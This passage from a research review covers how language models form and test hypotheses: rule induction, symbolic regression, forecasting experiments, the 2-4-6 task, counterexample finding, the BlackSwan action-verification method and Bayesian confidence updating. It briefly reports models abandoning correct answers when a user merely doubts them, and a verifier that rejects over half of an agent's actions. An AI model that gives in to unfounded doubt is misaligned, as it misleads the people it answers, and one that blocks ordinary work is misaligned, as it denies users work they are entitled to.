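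Evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning improves the proposals. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 inferred a hidden chess rule with 55 to 65 per cent accuracy, while reasoning models scored below 25 per cent. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), reasoning models were generally better at discovering which category of words a hidden rule allowed. When models failed at this task, they were more likely to propose rules about the words' surface features than about their meaning.

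### Keeping several rules in play

A model that keeps only its best rule has no way to say how much better it is than the next one. Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, kept a small population of rules, each with a weight that represents its probability. Their system repeats the following steps:

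1. GPT-4 Turbo proposes rules in ordinary language, and GPT-3.5 translates them into code. Shorter rules start with a higher probability.
2. GPT-4 Turbo suggests experiments that could support or refute each rule.
3. Software picks the experiment with the largest expected gain in information and carries it out.
4. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the rules that explain the results worst and leaves the best ones alone.
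5. Software updates the weights and tends to drop rules with low ones.

The update follows Bayes' rule:

new weight ∝ old weight × P(result given the rule)

(The full calculation also corrects for how likely the language model was to propose each rule.)

They tested the system on a version of Zendo, a game in which players build scenes out of coloured blocks to discover a hidden rule. Suppose the first scene, which obeys the rule, has two red blocks. Four candidate rules fit this scene, and each starts with a weight of 0.25. The table gives each rule's prediction for three possible experiments.

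| Candidate rule | Three red blocks | One red block | One red, one blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a red block | yes | yes | yes |
| All blocks are red | yes | yes | no |
| There are at least two blocks | yes | no | yes |
| No block is blue | yes | yes | no |
| Expected information, in bits | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |

Testing three red blocks would be uninformative because all four candidates predict the same result. The software would instead choose a scene with one red and one blue block, because two candidates predict that it obeys the hidden rule and two predict that it doesn't. If the scene obeys the rule, the probability of each of the first two candidates rises to 0.5 and that of the other two falls to zero.

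Piriyakulkij and colleagues also tried "fuzzy" rules, which allow for exceptions. If each candidate predicts correctly only 90 per cent of the time, the weights become 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05. A fuzzy rule therefore keeps some weight after one bad result and can regain more later. This is a numerical answer to Duhem's difficulty, since the learner lowers its confidence in the hypothesis without having to reject it.

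After seven experiments, players classified eight new scenes, half of which obeyed the rule, so guessing would score 4 on average. People averaged 5.26, and a language model playing directly averaged 4.60. The system scored 5.35 with fuzzy rules and 6.55 with strict ones. Strict rules had an advantage because the hidden rules had no exceptions. The fuzzy version was more like people, explaining 57 per cent of the variation in their accuracy across rules and types of scene, compared with 10 per cent for the strict version.

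Much of the improvement over direct play probably came from writing explicit rules and checking them. A version that refined strict rules without updating a weighted population after each experiment still scored 6.18. The language models were useful for proposing and revising rules but did not consistently beat random choice at proposing experiments, so the software's choice in step 3 matters.

### Equations that a model can't recall

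Scientific hypotheses are often equations, and recall is a problem here too, because a model can reproduce a known equation from its training. If the variables are two masses, a distance and a force, it can write down Newton's law of gravitation without using any data.

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, built 239 tasks to prevent this. For 111 of them, they took equations from Feynman's physics lectures and solved them for a different variable. With Newton's law, such a task might ask for the distance:

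r = √(Gm₁m₂/F)

The other 128 tasks combine familiar terms with invented ones. For a chemical reaction in which A is the concentration, the rate might include the familiar term −kA² and an invented one such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴). The language model proposes equations, and software returns information about how well they fit the data. Each task allows up to 1,000 calls to the model.

The best combination of method and model found the right form for 31.5 per cent of the rearranged equations. The best score for the invented equations was 28.1 per cent, in materials science, but the same combination scored only 2.8 per cent in chemistry. Models that saw no data did much worse, scoring at most 7.2 per cent on the rearranged equations. This was partly because Shojaee and colleagues had removed rearranged problems that a model could solve without data.

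An equation can fit the data well and still have the wrong form. With Llama 3.1 8B, one method's equations came within 10 per cent of every test value in 88 per cent of the materials tasks, but had the right form in only 4 per cent. The form matters when someone uses the equation outside the range of the original data. Methods that found the right form more often also predicted values beyond that range better.

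These experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024, and later scores on the benchmark haven't been much higher. *SR-Scientist* (2025) tried larger open models on the invented equations and found the right form for about 5 per cent with an existing method and 7 per cent with its own method running on GPT-OSS-120B. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) also reports single-digit percentages across the methods it tested. But *L2G-SR* (2026), from October, still used Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen model with four billion weights, so we can't yet tell much from the benchmark about the strongest current models.

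### Forecasting real experiments

*ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) asked models to predict the findings of 45 recent papers on materials. A model first gets only the topic and the research question, then also the null hypothesis, which usually states that the factor under study has no effect, and finally the experimental procedure. At each stage GPT-5 breaks the prediction and the paper's findings into separate claims and scores how well they agree.

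Given only the topic and the question, GPT-5.4 scored about 0.70 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. In one example, about plastic reinforced with plant fibres, it got the main relationships right but also predicted an optimum level that the paper did not report.

The set-up gave the models a lot of help in reaching a score of 0.70. GPT-5 wrote each research question after reading the paper, so the question already pointed towards something worth finding. Lew and colleagues also extracted the findings in a way that favoured those contradicting the null hypothesis. A model given the null hypothesis "the treatment has no effect on strength" can therefore do well by predicting an effect. This may be why adding the null hypothesis raised scores more than adding the procedure did. GPT-5 was also the judge and one of the four models tested.

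*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test, with 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers published after March 2025. Some were multiple choice, some needed a written prediction, and some needed a number within a range that experts judged acceptable. The models could not search the web.

On Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scored 25.3 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 23.1 and GPT-5.2 20.6. Human experts scored about 20 per cent in their own subfields. The weakest of the 15 models, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 14.7 per cent, which is close to guessing. Two in five questions were multiple choice with three or four options. If each had one right answer, guessing on those alone would score 10 to 13 per cent overall. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

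The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their own predictions would be right. Both rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5 per cent of the time on questions they rated 1 and about 80 per cent on those they rated 5. They averaged about 20 per cent overall, so they can have given the top rating to no more than about a quarter of the questions. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time whatever rating they gave.

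Sehwag and colleagues found that the models also did better on the questions that experts rated as predictable. A laboratory could therefore use an expert's judgement to decide which of a model's predictions to take seriously.

The models also had trouble choosing what to assume, or, in Duhem's terms, supplying auxiliary assumptions. Background facts selected by experts raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, and repeating facts that a model already knew generally helped. Background facts that the models wrote themselves usually lowered accuracy.

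### How much a hypothesis rules out

The 0.70 on *ProjectionBench* and the 20-odd per cent on *SciPredict* are different kinds of score, but the gap also reflects how specific the predictions had to be. On *ProjectionBench*, a model can get credit for predicting that a treatment makes a material stronger. A numerical question on *SciPredict* requires it to predict how much stronger, and models generally did worst on those questions.

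One way to measure this is

content = −log₂ P(results that the hypothesis allows)

where the probability is the one a well-informed person would give before hearing the hypothesis. Suppose there are 20 equally likely results for the fibre-reinforced plastic, ten with higher strength and ten with lower. "The treatment affects strength" allows all 20 and has a content of 0 bits. "The treatment raises strength" allows ten and has 1 bit. "The treatment raises strength by 10 to 15 per cent", if only one of the 20 results falls in that range, has about 4.3 bits. The last claim is also the most likely to be wrong, so a fair benchmark would report content and accuracy together.

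Ratings of novelty and plausibility don't measure whether a hypothesis makes checkable predictions. ScholarEval, one of the benchmarks that Lew and colleagues compare with their own, uses the published literature to grade research ideas on their soundness and contribution. That can identify an idea that somebody has already tried, but a hypothesis can sound new and sensible and still be compatible with every possible result.

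When GPT-4 condensed its 64 candidate rules for one ARC puzzle in Wang and colleagues' experiment, it produced an instruction to take the coloured shapes and "expand or duplicate them according to the specified pattern". The instruction never specifies the pattern, so it rules out very few grids. GPT-4 still wrote a correct program from it, presumably because the examples were also in its context. The program could have been proved wrong, because it produced one particular grid for the new puzzle.

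## Do models run tests that could prove their hypotheses wrong?

Most of the models tested so far mainly try cases that fit their hypothesis, and such tests often can't expose what is wrong with it. Some of the stronger reasoning models are exceptions. In one 2026 experiment, the most successful model aimed nearly three-quarters of its tests at cases its hypothesis ruled out. Much of this research builds on a task the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960.

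### The 2-4-6 task

Wason's experimenter told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule. They tried to discover the rule by proposing other triples, and the experimenter told them whether each one fitted. They had 45 minutes and could announce a rule at any time.

The hidden rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but a natural first hypothesis is "even numbers rising by two". Every triple that fits this hypothesis also fits the rule, so natural tests such as 8-10-12 and 20-22-24 always get a yes. Someone could propose such triples for the full 45 minutes without learning that the hypothesis is wrong. The triple 1-2-3 is a better test, because the hypothesis predicts a no and the experimenter's yes refutes it. The triple 6-4-2 also falls outside the hypothesis, but it doesn't refute it, because the answer is no, as predicted.

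Six participants announced the correct rule on their first attempt, and 21 found it eventually. According to *Failing to Falsify*, the six had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current hypothesis for every triple that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for participants whose first announcement was wrong. Psychologists came to treat the preference for triples that fit the current hypothesis as confirmation bias.

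Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of this behaviour is better described as a positive test strategy, a general tendency to try cases where one expects the rule to hold. This strategy can refute a hypothesis, provided that the hypothesis is wrong in the right way:

| Hypothesis | Hidden rule | Refuting test | Kind of test |
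|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers rising by two | Any rising numbers | 1-2-3, answer yes | Negative |
| Any rising numbers | Even numbers rising by two | 1-2-3, answer no | Positive |
| Three even numbers | Any rising numbers | 6-4-2, answer no, or 1-2-3, answer yes | Positive or negative |

Only a negative test can refute a hypothesis that is too narrow, and only a positive test can refute one that is too broad. Either may work if the hypothesis merely overlaps with the rule. People who don't know the rule can't tell which case applies, so it makes sense to mix the two kinds of test. Wason's participants did badly with positive tests because the example 2-4-6 suggests a rule much narrower than the real one. Counting negative tests is therefore a fair way to measure good testing only where hypotheses are usually too narrow.

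### Eleven model settings and 80 episodes

*Failing to Falsify* turned Wason's task into a larger experiment. A model first sees a triple that fits the hidden rule. It then alternates between stating its best guess at the rule and proposing a new triple, for up to 45 rounds. It is told whether each triple fits the rule, but not whether its guess is right.

Each starting triple fits four different rules. For example, the numbers 97, 67, 37 are all prime, are all positive, include at least one prime, and never increase. Each of the four served as the hidden rule in a separate episode, so the model could not succeed just by favouring one kind of answer. There were 80 test episodes. Software translated each guess into a short program and ran it on the model's next test triple to check whether that triple fit the guess.

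The eleven settings came from eight models because the researchers ran three Qwen3 models twice, with thinking mode on (as reasoning models) and off. The table shows seven of the models under Wason's original instructions.

| Model | Thinking | Rule found (%) | Right at first guess (%) | Incompatible tests per compatible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | 6 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 21 | 9 | 0.15 |
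| Qwen3-14B | off | 23 | 18 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | on | 34 | 13 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 33 | 23 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 41 | 15 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | off | 11 | 11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | off | 21 | 5 | 0.37 |
| QwQ-32B | on | 50 | 11 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | on | 73 | 9 | 0.66 |

Every model proposed more triples that fit its hypothesis than triples that didn't. Turning on thinking made all three Qwen3 models more successful, even though they then proposed a smaller share of triples that didn't fit. For Qwen3-32B, that share fell from one in three to about one in eight.

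The first-guess column helps explain this. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B named the right rule before any test in 23 per cent of episodes and found it by testing in only about another 10 per cent. With thinking, it found the rule by testing in another 26 per cent of episodes. All of GPT-4o's successes were first guesses. So thinking mainly helped the models learn from test results, even when the tests they chose were rather uninformative.

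Across all settings and instructions, models that ran more incompatible tests tended to find more rules, but the pattern was less consistent within individual models. Under the original instructions, four of the six thinking models ran a larger share of incompatible tests in the episodes they solved than in those they didn't, while Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B did the opposite.

The scoring was also generous, because a model got credit for stating the correct rule once, even if it replaced the rule in the next round. The task therefore measures whether a model can find the rule, but not whether it would keep it.

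### Instructions borrowed from psychology

The paper then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. In "Think in Opposites", the model picks a feature of the example and tests a triple with the opposite feature. If the example is 12, −36, −36 and the model suspects that the last two numbers must be equal, it might test 2-4-6, where they differ.

Under the other instruction, "Dual-Goal", triples that fit the hidden rule are called DAX, those that don't are called MED, and the model has to describe both. Testing a triple that doesn't fit the model's hypothesis then becomes a way to learn about MED instead of a failed attempt at DAX.

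The paper's main result is that such instructions raised average success from 42 to 56 per cent, but these figures match the average for the six thinking settings only. Without thinking, the five models averaged 19 per cent under the original instructions, 25 with Think in Opposites and 13 with Dual-Goal. A model that writes a one-line answer without reasoning first has little room to follow a strategy.

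The results by type of rule fit Klayman and Ha's argument well. The hidden rules that concerned only the signs of the numbers are broad. For instance, about one in eight triples within the permitted range is all positive, while only about one in 500 is all primes. With Dual-Goal, the thinking models' average success rose from 14 to 72 per cent on sign rules, but fell from 65 to 57 per cent on rules about number properties, which include "all primes" and other narrow rules. Pushing a model towards negative tests seems to help most where its guesses are likely to be too narrow. However, each model had only 15 episodes with sign rules and 25 with number properties, and sign rules may also suit Dual-Goal because their opposites are easy to describe.

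A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests why models favour positive tests. The researchers gave the three Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules and told them that all were equally likely. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests, which had been between 0.14 and 0.19 in the main experiment, rose to 0.55, 0.87 and 1.00 without any advice about how to test. The models succeeded between 69 and 79 per cent of the time, and adding Think in Opposites raised this by 9 points for the smallest model but by no more than about 2 for the others. The comparison with the main experiment is rough because this set-up was easier and allowed only four tests. But some of what looks like confirmation bias may be a failure to think of a second hypothesis. A model considering only one rule has endless negative tests to choose from and little reason to prefer any of them.

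### Training the habit

An instruction helps only when somebody includes it, so the researchers tried to train Qwen3 models to test hypotheses as Think in Opposites directs without being told to. They used 72,000 test turns that a model had written under that instruction, and removed the instruction from the training examples.

Training on its own turns raised Qwen3-32B's rate of finding the rule from 41 to 64 per cent of episodes. Qwen3-8B rose from 21 to 35 per cent, though with 80 episodes that gain could just barely be chance. When Qwen3-8B was trained on Qwen3-32B's turns instead, it reached 59 per cent.

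The paper tested whether this training on number rules carried over to the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists devised to study causal reasoning in children. Some objects, called blickets, turn on a machine. Depending on the hidden rule, the machine may need at least one blicket, exactly one or all of them. The model places objects on the machine, sees whether it turns on, and has to identify the blickets and the rule. Qwen3-32B's success rate over 192 episodes rose from 57 to 77 per cent after the training. Qwen3-8B's went from 32 to 34 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

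The pattern was reversed in mathematics. When the models got a competition problem wrong, they were told so and could try again, up to five more times. Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60 per cent of the AIME 2025 problems after training, compared with 33 per cent before. The larger model's rise from 73 to 80 per cent was not statistically significant.

Each kind of transfer was reliable for only one of the two models, and it was a different model for each kind. The mathematics test also lacked a comparison with models trained on ordinary test turns, so the improvement may have come from practice at long exchanges with feedback rather than from a habit of looking for refutations. Because the models were told that their answers were wrong, this is not intrinsic self-correction.

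### Hidden categories of words

*FALSIFYBENCH* was designed with Klayman and Ha's argument in mind, so the model's first hypothesis is almost certainly too narrow. In one game, the model sees three items, "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis". All are vertebrates, but the hidden rule is "animal". A model that guesses "vertebrate" can test any number of fish and birds, and they will all fit the rule. To discover its mistake, it has to test invertebrates, such as three insects.

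The benchmark has 100 such games, with hidden rules such as "plant", "food" and "artifact". A model has 20 turns, and in each it either tests three items or guesses the rule and is told whether the guess is right. The same model, in separate conversations, also acts as the judge that answers the tests. This could have distorted the results, since a model with poor knowledge of animals would give itself wrong answers, but human checks of sampled answers showed that judging errors had little effect on which models succeeded.

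Among the twelve models, GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule most often, in 75 per cent of games, followed by the open model GPT-OSS-120B with 68 per cent. The best model without reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41 per cent. The smallest models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, found it in only 12 and 21 per cent of games despite their reasoning training, less often than any model without reasoning training.

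Only 27 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66 to 82 per cent for the models without reasoning training. Across all twelve models, those with a higher share of positive tests tended to succeed less often (correlation −0.78). The same pattern appeared within GPT-5.2-Chat's games, where 20 per cent of its tests were positive when it succeeded and 50 per cent when it failed. Difficulty accounts for some of this, because the "artifact" games had both the lowest success rate and the most positive tests.

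The researchers also compared the hypothesis with the hidden rule at every test turn, using GPT-5-Mini to label how the two overlapped. In all models except GPT-5.2-Chat, more than half of the hypotheses were too narrow, as the design intended. Tests refuted the current hypothesis 59 per cent of the time for GPT-OSS-20B, 50 per cent for GPT-5.2-Chat and 18 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. Models that ran fewer positive tests refuted more of their hypotheses, with a correlation of −0.94. This follows largely from the design, since a positive test can't refute a hypothesis that is too narrow. The comparison between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2-Chat is more informative, because GPT-OSS-20B refuted its hypotheses more often but found fewer of the rules.

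One of GPT-5.2-Chat's failed games shows another problem. The starting items were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid, and the rule was "artifact". The model began well. It suspected devices with electromagnetic coils, then tested a capacitor, a resistor and a diode and found that they conformed too. It next suspected electrical components, but a gear, a spring and a pulley also conformed. Happiness, freedom and velocity did not, so it guessed "tangible physical objects", which was wrong.

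The model then tried the idea that every word had two syllables, before returning to engineering terms and machine parts. Turn 10 showed that a rock, a tree and a river did not fit the rule, and turn 14 showed that a desk, a sofa and a lamp did. Together these results point clearly to man-made objects. The model had already guessed "man-made components of engineered systems", but it never tried the simpler hypothesis of man-made objects in general.

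The model suspected that the rule was "contains the letter 'o'" and tested "chair", "car" and "computer". All three fit the actual rule, which refuted the hypothesis because "chair" and "car" have no "o". The model misread the result as support and guessed "contains the letter 'o'".

Nine of its fourteen tests in this game were negative, so too little negative testing can't have been the main problem. It lacked the right hypothesis. GPT-5.2-Chat got sidetracked by spelling or syllables at least once in 92 per cent of the games it lost.

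### Why the two experiments differ on reasoning

In *Failing to Falsify*, turning on reasoning made tests more one-sided, while in *FALSIFYBENCH* the reasoning models mostly ran far more negative tests than the others. These findings are compatible because the first experiment changed only the reasoning mode and kept the weights the same, whereas the second compared models that also differed in size, age and training. The strongest reasoning models in *FALSIFYBENCH* may test well for reasons that have little to do with whether they write out their reasoning on a given turn.

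The two experiments also measured different things. *FALSIFYBENCH* used a language model to judge whether the player intended a test to confirm or to challenge its hypothesis. *Failing to Falsify* used a program to check whether the triple fitted the stated guess, regardless of what the model intended. When run without thinking, most of its models wrote only about 6 to 14 tokens per turn, just enough for a guess or a triple. Such a model may propose a triple that contradicts its guess because it hasn't worked out whether the triple fits. The program would still count this as a negative test, which could make models without thinking look better at testing than they are.

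The tasks also differ in the kind of test they require. At the start of every *FALSIFYBENCH* game, the model needs negative tests. In the number task, the hidden rule may be "all primes" while the model guesses "at least one prime", in which case it needs a positive test.

In both experiments, stronger models tended to test better. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success in the number task and the highest ratio of incompatible tests among the thinking models. But the newest models in either experiment date from early 2026, so it is unknown how the strongest models of late 2026 choose their tests.

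### After a refuting result

A well-chosen test does little good if the model responds to a contradiction only by adding exceptions to its hypothesis. GPT-4 often did this in Qiu and colleagues' experiments instead of looking for another rule. In a small pilot, eleven models from 2024 tried to find ten hidden rules about lists of integers. They didn't consistently try to refute their hypotheses, although the prompt warned them against confirmation bias, and some added special cases to rules that the evidence contradicted. The best model found only four of the rules.

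Patching isn't always a mistake, because some rules really do have exceptions. (How much confidence a model should lose after a bad result is a separate question, which researchers have studied with the card game Eleusis.)

### Counterexamples to wrong programs

In the tasks so far, the tester doesn't know whether the hypothesis is wrong. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) removes that uncertainty. Its benchmark, REFUTE, gives a model a programming problem and an incorrect solution submitted in a competition. The model has to find a counterexample, an input for which the program gives the wrong output. Human experts had already found one for every program, and software can check a proposed counterexample by running the code.

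A program that is only slightly wrong gives the correct output for most inputs. In the earlier online shop example, where the discount should start at 100 euros, a program that gives it only above 100 euros still bills orders of 50 and 200 euros correctly. The only counterexample is an order of exactly 100 euros. To find it, the tester has to read the code closely enough to see where it departs from the rule.

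The best system in February 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort and the ability to run code, found counterexamples for fewer than 9 per cent of the wrong programs. Its competition rating suggests it could have solved up to 48 per cent of the problems from scratch. Although that figure is an estimate and concerns a different task, the gap is surprising, because a model that can write a correct program can run it and the faulty one on many inputs and look for a difference. This doesn't work for every flaw, since some appear only on rare or very large inputs, but it ought to catch some.

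Sinha and colleagues argued that existing benchmarks only test whether models can produce solutions, and that researchers need more "inverse" benchmarks, which ask for counterexamples to subtly wrong solutions. Their scores come from an early reasoning model that is now more than a year and a half old. Models have become much better at coding since then, so the 9 per cent score is a baseline for comparison but weak evidence of what current models can do.

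### Committing to a refutation in advance

A person who has already seen the data can easily choose tests that the hypothesis will pass. Scientists guard against this by preregistering their studies, which means writing down their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to software agents.

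The BlackSwan method takes effect whenever an agent is about to change something, such as sending a payment. The hypothesis is that this action will do what the user wants. Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended, and one invited guest had cancelled by message. The agent finds the bill and the guest list and prepares the payment requests. If it checks only whether the amount and the list are right, it will find that they match the invitation and request money from the guest who cancelled.

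BlackSwan goes through three steps before the action can run:

1. **Expect.** The model states what the action should achieve.
2. **Suspect.** Without looking at anything new, it lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, each tied to a part of the code. In the dinner example, one might be that somebody on the guest list did not come.
3. **Test.** It looks for evidence on every suspicion, using only operations that change nothing, such as reading messages. It must then mark each one as true, false or impossible to settle in advance.

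If any suspicion proves true, the agent withholds the action and drafts another. A suspicion the agent can test only by taking the action, such as a possible network failure, doesn't block the action.

Oh and colleagues tested BlackSwan mainly on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications in which agents carry out requests for fictitious users. On the harder set of 417 tasks, an agent using Qwen3.5-27B without thinking completed 48.0 per cent with no verification and 81.5 per cent with BlackSwan. With thinking, the figures were 58.4 and 84.7 per cent. ACCORD, an earlier method that looks for evidence in favour of an action, reached 69.8 per cent with thinking according to its developers and 63.5 per cent in Oh and colleagues' reconstruction. The reconstruction may have understated ACCORD's performance, but BlackSwan also beat the developers' figure.

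A further experiment separated the two ideas behind the method. The model looked either for ways the action could be wrong or for conditions that had to hold for the action to be right. It either wrote these down before testing or formed them as it went along. The table gives the percentage of tasks the model completed without thinking.

| What the model looks for | Written down before testing | Formed during testing |
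|---|---|---|
| Ways the action could be wrong | 81.6 | 72.7 |
| Conditions for the action to be right | 76.0 | 72.6 |

Looking for refutations added 5.6 points when the model settled on its suspicions before testing, but made almost no difference when it formed them during testing. This supports Popper's demand that scientists state in advance what would refute their hypotheses. It also suggests that telling an agent to try to prove itself wrong may achieve little if the agent can choose its suspicions to fit evidence it has already found.

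The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because a written list also requires the model to give a verdict on every item. A model that forms its doubts along the way can drop an inconvenient one without mentioning it. In practice, writing the list first provides both advantages, and an agent's designer would want both.

BlackSwan's suspicions seem to track failure rather than just reflect a general reluctance to act. At the last action of a task, it objected in 20.7 per cent of the tasks that the agent failed and 2.9 per cent of those it completed. ACCORD objected in 1.8 per cent of failed tasks and 4.1 per cent of completed ones, so its objections at that point did not predict failure. However, BlackSwan rejected 54.4 per cent of all the actions it examined, compared with 8.4 per cent for ACCORD.

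With three of the four models that Oh and colleagues tried, this checking let the agent complete between 1.39 and 2.25 times as many tasks, but at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. The gain was smaller for GLM-5.3-Flash, which already completed 77.5 per cent of the tasks without verification and reached 83.5 per cent with it. The method also can't resolve a truly ambiguous request. The agent can raise the same suspicion about every new draft, so it would do better to ask the user what they meant.

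## How far do models move when evidence goes against them?

Models often change their confidence too much or too little, and the same model can do both. In a 2025 experiment, Google's Gemma 3 12B became more confident in an answer merely because the answer was still visible to it. When another model disagreed, it lost more than twice as much confidence as it should have. In a card game from early 2026, most of the newer models tested were still far too confident in their hypotheses.

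To call a change too large or too small, one has to know the right size. Researchers usually take it from Bayes' rule.

### Bayes' rule in odds

Suppose a physicist is 95 per cent confident that a familiar law holds in a new setting, and considers only one rival. The odds are then 19 to 1 for the familiar law. Each observation changes them as follows:

odds for rival after = odds for rival before × P(observation given rival) / P(observation given familiar law)

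The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If each observation is three times as probable under the rival, two of them multiply the rival's odds by 9, but the odds still favor the familiar law by 19 to 9. A third raises the factor to 27, and the odds then favor the rival by 27 to 19.

So the physicist is right to prefer the familiar law after two contrary observations and the rival after three, but confidence in the familiar law should start to fall after the first. The table gives the remaining confidence in that law, in per cent, for an ideal learner and two faulty ones. One faulty learner gives each observation half its proper weight, by using √3 in place of 3, and the other gives it double weight, by using 9.

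| Contrary observations | Ideal | Half weight | Double weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 1 | 86 | 92 | 68 |
| 2 | 68 | 86 | 19 |
| 3 | 41 | 79 | 3 |
| 4 | 19 | 68 | 0.3 |

The half-weight learner under-updates and needs twice as many observations to reach the same point. The double-weight learner over-updates and rejects the law after two observations, when the law is still more likely true than false.

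After one observation, all three would name the same law as their best guess, so an experiment has to measure confidence before and after the evidence, not just the final answer. It also matters whether the observations are independent. If they all came from one faulty instrument, multiplying their ratios would greatly overstate the case for the rival.

### A visible answer and a contrary adviser

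In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told the model which option another language model had supposedly chosen and how often that adviser was right. The adviser was fictional, so they could set its answer and accuracy. They calculated the model's confidence from its next-token probabilities, with a correction that brought confidence closer to accuracy.

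Before the second question, the researchers either left the model's first answer in the context or replaced it with "xx" so that the model had no record of its choice, a manipulation that is impossible with people.

When Gemma could see its first answer and got no advice, it never changed that answer, and its confidence was 0.21 too high on average. When the answer was hidden, the error was only 0.001. In a second task, where Gemma had to pick the even number out of two, the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5 per cent of these substituted answers, compared with 8.8 per cent of its own, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw.

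Gemma overreacted to advice that contradicted it. With its first answer hidden, its confidence changed on average by 2.58 times the ideal amount. When the adviser agreed with Gemma, the change was 1.095 times the ideal. An error of the first size can reverse a choice. For example, if a model is 80 per cent confident and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time picks the other option, the odds for the first answer should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7. That is a confidence of 63 per cent, so the model should keep its answer. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave it about 37 per cent confident, and it would switch.

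An ideal learner changes its answer only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With advisers who were right 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the time, Gemma switched about half the time when its confidence was 77, 92 and 96 per cent respectively. The first result is the oddest, because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question is no better than chance, and the prompt included this fact.

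Contrary advice got more weight than supporting advice, so this isn't confirmation bias in the usual sense. When the first answer stays visible, as it does in ordinary conversation, the two errors partly cancel. Gemma's confidence after contrary advice was only 0.086 too high in that condition, so someone looking only at the final figure would have thought it weighed advice quite well.

GPT-4o showed both errors too. OpenAI's o1-preview also favoured its visible answers, but Kumaran and colleagues couldn't measure its confidence. Giving too much weight to contrary advice may partly explain why models give up right answers when a user merely doubts them. But all these models are from 2024 or early 2025, and Huang and Zhang's results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that some current models are much steadier.

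### Withdrawing a conclusion

New information can also remove the support for a conclusion without saying anything about whether it is true. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, tested this with a data set called Belief-R, which they based on an experiment in psychology from 1989. A model first reads two premises:

- If she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library.
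- She has an essay to finish.

Given two premises, the model should answer that a student will study late in the library. It then gets a third premise, "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library". With this premise added, most people answer that she may or may not study late, since the library could be closed. If the third premise is instead about having textbooks to read, most people keep the first conclusion, because textbooks are just another reason to go.

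Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models on problems that required withdrawing a conclusion and problems that required keeping it, then averaged each model's accuracy on the two kinds. The best models scored around 50 per cent. A model that always withdrew its conclusion, or never did, would get the same score, because it would get every problem of one kind right and every problem of the other kind wrong. Models that did well on one kind usually did badly on the other. Asking them to reason step by step hardly helped.

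But the answer key marks a logically valid answer wrong. The question asked what "necessarily had to follow", and in classical logic adding a premise can't invalidate a conclusion, so a model should still conclude that she will study late. Wilie and colleagues took the correct answers from human annotators and kept only the problems on which at least four out of five agreed, discarding about a third. The low scores therefore at least partly reflect a failure to read the sentences as people do.

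*DeltaLogic* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity. It inserts, deletes or replaces one premise in an existing logic problem, with a known effect on the answer. Small models that did well on the original problems still failed on the edited ones, and models of similar size failed in different ways. The largest had about four billion weights, so these results are weak evidence about the leading models.

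### Changes that lean one way

Nobody knows how much a model should change its confidence on an open question, such as whether a government will fall. Researchers can still look for bias by checking whether the direction of its changes is predictable. A rational learner shouldn't be able to predict whether its confidence will next rise or fall, because if it expected a rise, it should already be more confident.

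The physicist's case shows why. If the contrary observation has a probability of 0.25 under the familiar law and 0.75 under the rival, the physicist expects to see it with a probability of 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.275. Confidence in the familiar law will fall to 86.4 per cent if the observation occurs and rise to 98.3 per cent if it doesn't. Weighted by the probabilities of the two outcomes, these confidence levels average exactly 95 per cent, the starting value. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

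He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned it into a test. For many questions, they fitted the line

change in belief = β₁ × earlier belief + β₀ + error

A rational learner has a β₁ of 0. If β₁ is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, so the reasoning reinforces the model's initial leaning. This is called belief entrenchment.

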